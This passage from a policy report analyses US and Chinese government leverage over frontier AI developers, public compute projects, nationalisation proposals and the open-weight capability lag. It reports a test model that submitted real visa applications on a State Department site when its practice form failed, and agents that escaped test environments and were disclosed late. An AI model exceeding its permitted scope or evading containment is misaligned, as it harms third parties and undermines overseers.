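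Requests like this take only days, but outsiders cannot tell what the government asked for, what the company agreed to or whether the next company would get the same treatment. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American testing would have little basis for doing so.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic grew out of a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models failed early in 2026. On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that allow the department to keep a supplier's products out of its contracts and out of subcontractors' work on them.

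Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different decisions. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the first designation. The statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system, and the judge found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

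On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* identifies the difference in wording between this law and the one behind the first designation as the reason the two courts could reach opposite results on the same facts. The appeals court also found that the dispute was about a contract term rather than Anthropic's public advocacy.

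The evidence for the risk was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, and that the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a request during combat. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

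The majority based its reasoning on the government's dependence on its supplier. A military that uses a commercial model is also subject to the maker's decisions about what the model should refuse, and the court accepted that this could itself be a security risk.

Excluding Anthropic does not solve that problem, because it gives the Pentagon no right to use Claude on the terms it wanted, and it also takes the model away from the Pentagon's own staff. For Anthropic, the contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in spring 2026. The greater danger to the company is that other defence contractors may drop Claude to protect their own business with the Pentagon, although according to Mondaq they have no duty to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

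The government also acted inconsistently. In late June the Commerce Department cleared federal agencies to use Mythos 5, while the Pentagon was working to end all its dealings with Anthropic by 30 September. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling. The Californian judge's injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second stays in force unless Anthropic wins.

In National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, lawyers say that after the ruling, a power once associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may also apply to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. This could complicate an international agreement, because a developer that promised an oversight body never to allow a particular military use might face the same designation at home unless the US government had made the promise too.

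### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

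The companies made four commitments, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists. They would set up controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. Officials and companies met again on 3 December and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

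- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls. The companies also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

External audits would be an advance for companies that have so far checked themselves. But each company hires its own auditor, and the milestones the White House announced do not require anyone to share the findings with the government, let alone with other countries. A committee of the company's own board judges compliance. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to frontier models on their cloud platforms, have not signed.

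Penalties aside, the companies also have reason to keep these promises because a visible failure of the accord would strengthen the case for restrictive legislation. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in November that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that killed the industry.

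### The demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Its charter calls for improvements "under existing authorities" (Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*), so it started work without new legal powers.

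Its first action followed an error at Anthropic. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

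Anthropic told the State Department about the incident on 8 October. The next day the task force declared that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It did not say how it would enforce the rule or what penalty a company would face (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). But it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

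The policy became softer over the following weeks. On 15 October the task force asked Michael, its vice-chair, to design a reporting process. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Clayton said the next day that companies were responsible for what their products did, but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for the next 12 months, to encourage companies to report them. Bloomberg saw this as a move from threats to incentives, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Michael was still working on the standards, so five weeks after officials had announced the demand as mandatory,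 it had no procedure or penalty.

Under the voluntary practices, companies should report "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's rules or security measures by doing so. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this reverses the usual idea of a cyber incident, because the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target. The definition excludes cases where an attacker has hijacked the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page it reads, because the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed.

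A reporting rule can only work if companies notice incidents and admit to them. OpenAI and others took weeks or months to disclose several cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Anthropic told the State Department about the May visa application five months after the model submitted it.

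Enforcement may come from elsewhere in the government. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its work includes guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance efforts. That could eventually encourage companies to report or discourage them from doing so.

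### State laws and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, nine months before the federal task force asked for incident reports. According to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects whistleblowers and regulates how companies report risks internally. On 18 November California proposed adding safety standards and powers to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so its laws are hard for them to avoid.

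Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills on audits, tests before release, incident reporting and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass after the Democrats' gains in November. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By his count, the Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need many Republican votes. Until an AI bill becomes law, most federal control over frontier models depends on the president's existing powers and on what companies agree to.

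### Who depends on whom

One could conclude from the June order that American companies control their models only as long as the government allows it. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, yet it withdrew its two best products in an evening after receiving a letter that gave no reasons. OpenAI's willingness to limit GPT-5.6 after only a request supports the same conclusion.

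The opposite view is that the government depends on the companies, which have the models and the people who understand them. The strongest evidence for this is the Pentagon dispute, in which the department had a contract, a large budget and a favourable court ruling but still could not get Claude on its own terms. The June case also supports it. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon and then spent two weeks analysing the model with Anthropic's help.

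| Measure | What the government could do alone | What it needed from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Export order | Forbid access by foreigners, with penalties | Help in analysing the model and strengthening its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 request | Ask | A delayed release and access for testing |
| Supply-chain designation | Remove Claude from its own contracts | A model without the restrictions, which it never got |
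| Executive Order 14409 | Set up a testing scheme | Models to test |
| White House Accord | Convene the signatories and set dates | All of the controls and audits |
| Incident reporting | Demand reports and promise leniency | Knowledge that an incident had happened |

The US government can stop a company from offering a model, probably faster than any international body could, but it cannot easily make a company build something, reveal what it knows or keep experts who want to leave. The government would depend less on companies if it had more testers of its own and early access to models. It could go further if it were prepared to buy stakes in developers or nationalise them.

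Some American promises in an international agreement would therefore be more reliable than others. The United States could keep a promise to block a named model without much help from its developer, provided the developer had not published the weights, but it could report every serious incident only if the companies told it about them. Even the power to block depends for now on a disputed reading of export law and on the judgement of whoever runs the Commerce Department. Lutnick imposed and withdrew the June order within three weeks, so other governments would have good reason to ask for a statute before relying on such a power.

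## State direction in China, and governments that build their own capability

China's government has more ways to direct its AI developers than the US government does, but it doesn't own the leading ones either. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba and Xiaomi are public companies with foreign shareholders, Z.ai (Zhipu) listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and private investors finance Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

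### What Beijing controls, and what outsiders assume it controls

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the common assumption among outsiders that the Communist Party owns part of these developers or runs them from within. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), for example, states that China has no debate about public stakes in AI companies because the party "is expected to be a shareholder".

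| Means of control | On the public record | Known only from unnamed sources or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on services | Since August 2023, AI services for the Chinese public have needed a security assessment and registration with the internet regulator | That officials examine models still in training |
| Chip purchases | The regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip | That in September 2025 it told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip |
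| Funding | City investment funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai in 2025 | That state investors choose what Z.ai builds |
| Party presence | Companies must by law allow party branches; a state-linked investor owns 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary | That party branches decide which models to train or release |
| Staff travel | No published rule specific to AI staff | That officials advised AI executives to avoid the United States, and that DeepSeek held some employees' passports |
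| Foreign sales | Officials reversed the sale of the start-up Manus; exporters of listed AI technologies have had to register since October 2026 | That officials pressed particular companies to withhold their best models |

Companies must register when they offer a service to the public, but they can train, test and use a model internally without registering. The regulator can therefore block a product in China but is not guaranteed to see the strongest unreleased systems.

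The Manus case is the clearest example of state direction. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing still had power over the company. The Ministry of Commerce examined the deal, and a security review led by the state planning agency then reversed it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

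The state's power is weakest over chips. It can discourage companies from buying foreign ones, but it can't yet supply enough replacements. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing from overseas data centres. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, if Moonshot lost that access completely, it would expect the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, because capacity inside China could not make up the difference.

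Other developers are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. He called 2027 a critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Until they can, the US government may have more influence than the Chinese government over when Moonshot, a Chinese company, trains its next model.

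### Whether Beijing has restricted open release

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The story, which relied on unnamed sources, ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that the talks covered both closed and open models, and stressed that it was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect.

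Later that month Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness", and his next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Some observers took the first point as a decision in favour of open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because of the second point. He thought the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

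China took the first formal step on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control catalogue. Companies may not export the technologies in the catalogue, or may export them only with a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI technologies. The proposed bans include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code.

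For large models in general, ChinaTalk sets out three tests in the draft. An exporter would need a licence if a model met any one of them:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, roughly the number of its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or volume of use.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips and often use designs that activate only a small part of the model for each fragment of text, so their models can be very large without needing as much computing power to train. The third test could cover many more models and gives officials considerable discretion, because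 the draft names no ranking organisation and rankings often disagree.

The proposed licences cover weights, source code and training methods, but not access through an app or website. This is almost the reverse of the American order against Anthropic in June, which cut off foreigners' access to a service while the weights stayed in the United States. Each government targeted the channel its own companies use to reach foreign users.

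Open release would remain fairly easy under the draft. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licences for open-source AI and would exempt technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* shows that the ministry also promised easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July. Beijing could use that promise to attract members.

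The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary duty to register exports has applied since 16 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The government now has a record of who sends which models abroad, and these first two cases suggest that it was allowing such exports.

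Some developers became more cautious anyway. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. Ding and Anderson document no order to do so. The companies may have been preparing for the ban on attack tools, since it is unclear how officials would treat a general model that also writes malicious code. The companies also had their own reasons for caution. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

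Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now. That seems right for future models, because a ministry that grants licences automatically can also start refusing them, probably faster than a legislature could pass a ban. But it can't do anything about copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

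### Governments with their own computers

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for government-backed projects, which made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of these projects, according to Epoch AI, so a national AI programme is often a privately owned data centre with government support.

Few governments could train a frontier model without a private developer. The table compares governments' machines using the hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It assumes each machine does nothing else and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. On the same assumptions, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have trained the model in about two days.

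| Machine or programme | Approximate H100-equivalents | Time to train the model | Who builds or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,000 | 11 weeks | A national laboratory |
| Solstice, United States (planned) | 250,000 | 2 weeks | A national laboratory, with Nvidia and Oracle |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 250,000 | 2 weeks | Companies, with public money |
| Humain's first phase, Saudi Arabia | 45,000 | 11 weeks | A company owned by the state's wealth fund |
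| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,000 | 19 months | A public research institute |
| Chips lent to Sarvam AI, India | 4,000 | 28 months | A private developer, with public subsidy |

The US government comes closest to being able to do it alone. El Capitan has enough chips, but it exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and its owners are unlikely to give it up for 11 weeks. Solstice, which the Energy Department announced in October 2025, would have 100,000 newer chips for scientific work. It is part of the same effort as the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched that November to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data and train AI models for research. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, evidently expecting to need their models.

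A developer also needs more than a single training run. A national laboratory would first have to run its own experiments and find people who had trained models at this scale. It could probably hire some of them, but would have to compete with companies that pay far more. The strongest models of 2026 may also have taken several times as much computing power as the hypothetical one.

A public laboratory can train a large model by itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on about 4,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Based on the published size of the model and its training text, the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the amount in the table. Falcon 180B was a strong open model when it came out but not at the frontier, and private developers have since moved much further ahead.

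The Gulf states now have more ambitious plans that rely on American companies. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due around 2030. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. One unit of the campus is for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years. Both projects depend on American chips, and therefore on American export licences. The two governments may host frontier models without being able to build or direct them.

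Europe has a similar problem, though its money comes from a different source. The European Commission plans to put €20 billion towards up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, in partnership with companies. Each site would have enough computing power for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but the EU has no public team to make the attempt, so it would probably rely on Mistral or another private developer.

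India and Japan spend much of their AI funding on giving developers access to chips. Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, received around 4,000 H100s for six months to build a national model. India's largest project on Epoch's list, a one-gigawatt centre in Gujarat, belongs to the private group Reliance Industries. Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises computing for private developers, while the public ABCI 3.0 machine is too small to train a frontier model alone.

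Military and intelligence agencies mostly buy commercial models. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, the same size as Anthropic's. The four contracts total at most $800 million, which is too little to fund a rival programme. OpenAI spent about twenty times as much on cloud computing that year.

A secret military programme is harder to rule out. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have been a quarter of one per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, far too little to show up in Epoch's ownership estimates. But the programme would also need researchers from a small field, and their departure would be easier to notice than the chips. No public evidence suggests that any military has trained its own frontier model.

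### From a small stake to full nationalisation

Governments could also acquire the capability by taking over all or part of the companies that have it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with state shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on public contracts rather than a seizure, and that by that definition it is already under way.

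The US government took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. By June 2026 the stake had grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, and officials had held early talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares. Trump called the idea interesting. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's Sam Altman then floated a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 per cent each to American public funds.

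Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger public stake, acquired through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the big AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and use the votes and board seats that come with them. Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion in June, so half would be worth almost $2 trillion.

These proposals would give the state very different powers. Five per cent of Anthropic would have been worth at least $45 billion in the spring, but a non-voting stake would give the government no right to test a model or stop its release. Half the shares and seats on the board could give it both rights. The smaller proposal would mainly share profits and do almost nothing for an oversight body.

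Kalash sets out other gradual routes. A government can take a share of revenue, as Washington has tried with some chip exports, or ask for equity in return for computing power. India has reportedly considered taking a small stake in Sarvam this way. Allocating computing power may be the strongest of these tools, because a developer that relies on public chips has to return to the government for each new model. This would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent far more computing power than any government offers.

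The main danger of a public stake is a conflict of interest. A government that profits from a company has less reason to investigate it, enforce competition law against it or delay its best product. Kalash would therefore put any shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. That makes sense if the aim is to share profits, but it gives up the control that would make public ownership useful for safety.

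A full state-led project would go much further. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, and companies to work for the project much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. His main reasons were that start-ups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies and that a technology so powerful needed a government chain of command.

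As of December 2026 no such project is public, though the period he gave has not ended. The US government has become much more involved, but through orders, contracts and voluntary promises. The idea also has support on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered the case for a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compared its likely effects on racing, security and the concentration of power:

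- Merging the Western developers would end the race among them, but it might speed up the race with China, which could see the merger as a threat.
- One project would leave spies fewer places to attack. It would also be a more valuable target, and a government could help several companies with security without merging them.
- One project would have no domestic rivals to limit its power, and outsiders would have fewer ways to find out what it was doing.

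They tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, mostly because of the third point, which is the most convincing of the three. Competition between companies is a poor safeguard, as the rush to release models shows, but it keeps any one leadership from having sole use of the strongest systems. A merger would remove that limit and put the government of the day in charge of the combined project.

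### Whether nationalisation would simplify international oversight

A state-owned project seems much easier to bring into a treaty. If the US government owned the weights, it could make promises about them without first persuading or compelling Anthropic or OpenAI. It would know about incidents in its own laboratory, and it could open the site to inspectors without a company's consent.

However, ownership would add little to Washington's ability to stop a model, as the June export order showed. It would add more to the government's knowledge, the area where American promises are now weakest.

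Foreign governments would probably learn less about a classified government project than they do about companies' AI models. Customers, academics and outside evaluators can test the models that companies release, and independent researchers have exposed some incidents. A classified project would have no public customers, and its staff could face prosecution for speaking to outsiders.

Military use would make this worse. In a government project, outsiders might never learn of a disagreement like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and the military could remove any limits on autonomous weapons itself. That would give other states more reason to ask for inspections and the United States more reason to refuse them.

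The nuclear precedent supports that concern. The United States lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear plants under a voluntary agreement but can exclude sites of direct national security significance. A superintelligence project like the one Aschenbrenner described would almost certainly fall into that category.

The number of parties might not fall much either. An American merger could combine the five developers with the most compute into one, but China would still have at least half a dozen competing companies unless Beijing merged them too. Open-weight models would remain outside both projects.

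Nationalisation would therefore make an agreement easier to sign but harder to verify, unless governments settled the terms of inspection before the takeover. A law requiring private developers to report incidents and admit inspectors would give the US government much of the same knowledge without putting the models behind military secrecy.

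## How capabilities reach open-weight developers, small groups and individuals

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 without publishing its weights. In June the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which scored about the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from a set of standard tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the gap between the two at 3.4 months. Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a gaming PC, followed about two months after GLM-5.2. It scored one point higher than GLM-5.2 (Tunguz, *Birds don't fly like planes, neither does AI*). On this one measure, this level of performance went from one company's service to a home computer in about five and a half months.

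### The usual route

Most capabilities that spread this way go through four steps:

1. A developer with a great deal of computing power trains a model that can do something new. It sells access but keeps the weights.
2. Rivals match the model. They now know that the capability is possible, and they can draw on published research, newly hired staff, cheaper chips and often the first model's own answers.
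3. One of those rivals publishes its weights, perhaps because it can't sell as much access as the leaders and wants developers to build on its model.
4. Other people get the capability running on smaller machines. They store each weight less precisely, often in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter at some cost in quality. Developers also train small models that do as well as older large ones.

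The third step may not happen, because it depends on a company's decision. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship model. If Alibaba and the few other developers that publish the weights of strong models all stopped doing so, a new capability would stay with the companies that could train it themselves.

### How far behind open models are

In the broadest measurement, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

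Epoch used a lenient definition of catching up. It repeatedly resampled the test results to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score itself to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The true gap may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't score models that closed developers haven't released.

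For international oversight, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such skill in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test:

- In 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty.
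- In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. One of these simulations has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured in 2025. AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them and they include no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

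Later evidence suggests that those advances are harder to match. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It set a record for open models but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Comparison with the closed frontier | Date of estimate | Lag |
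|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability, combined score (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
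| Models that fit on one gaming chip (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

A half-year lag gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar, but the fixes only help if they reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

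### When a home computer is enough

The last row of the table gives Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware. Epoch worked out the largest model that fits in the memory of an RTX 5090, a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes that cost under $2,500. After setting aside some memory for the conversation and supporting software, it found room for about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each. It then compared the best open models below that size with the best models of any kind. The open models' average lag ranged from 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the test.

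Epoch notes that the lag may be longer in practical use because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Its calculation also assumes fairly short conversations, and models that reason at length need more memory.

The estimate is more than a year old, but newer models are consistent with it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in April 2026 the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 took up 15 gigabytes when compressed, and a much larger compressed DeepSeek model fitted on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lists workstations from about $2,000 to $9,000 that can run open models with around 120 billion weights.

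Small models often make up for their size by generating more text. Qwen3.8-27B produced nearly four times as much text as the median model in its class to reach its score, and someone running it on a single home machine has to wait while all of that text is generated.

### Why the richest developers stay ahead

The same progress that lets a small group match last year's best model also helps the largest developers build next year's. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computing *b*, which depends on the price of chips:

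*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

That computing produces a model with performance *p*, which depends on how good the training methods are:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, including for those with the largest budgets. They call this the performance effect.

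The access effect can be large. Training a program to recognise images in a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all benefit equally from such cost reductions. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual, by which time the large investor has moved on to something better.

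The real lead may be larger than in this basic version, because big developers also increase their spending and keep their best methods secret. It may shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve the result. Some harmful uses may have a ceiling too. A model that is good enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous even if another company has a better one.

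Leading developers can use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models do. Pilz, Heim and Brown are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a much stronger model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped to design.

### What catching up costs

Suppose that matching a particular capability costs $1 billion today, and that the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. The time until it costs $10 million, a hundredth as much, is log 100 ÷ log *r* years. Published estimates of *r* differ widely:

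- The 3-fold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range from 4.5 to 14.3, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a fall of 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the source of the 6-fold rate. It puts models on a common scale of capability and looks for later ones that match earlier ones with less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold.
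- The 16-fold rate is the median in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which tracks the least computing used to reach each of a series of test scores between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the same data gives almost 60-fold.

These rates reflect only better training methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which shortens the wait further.

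| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years from $1 billion to $10 million | Years if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |

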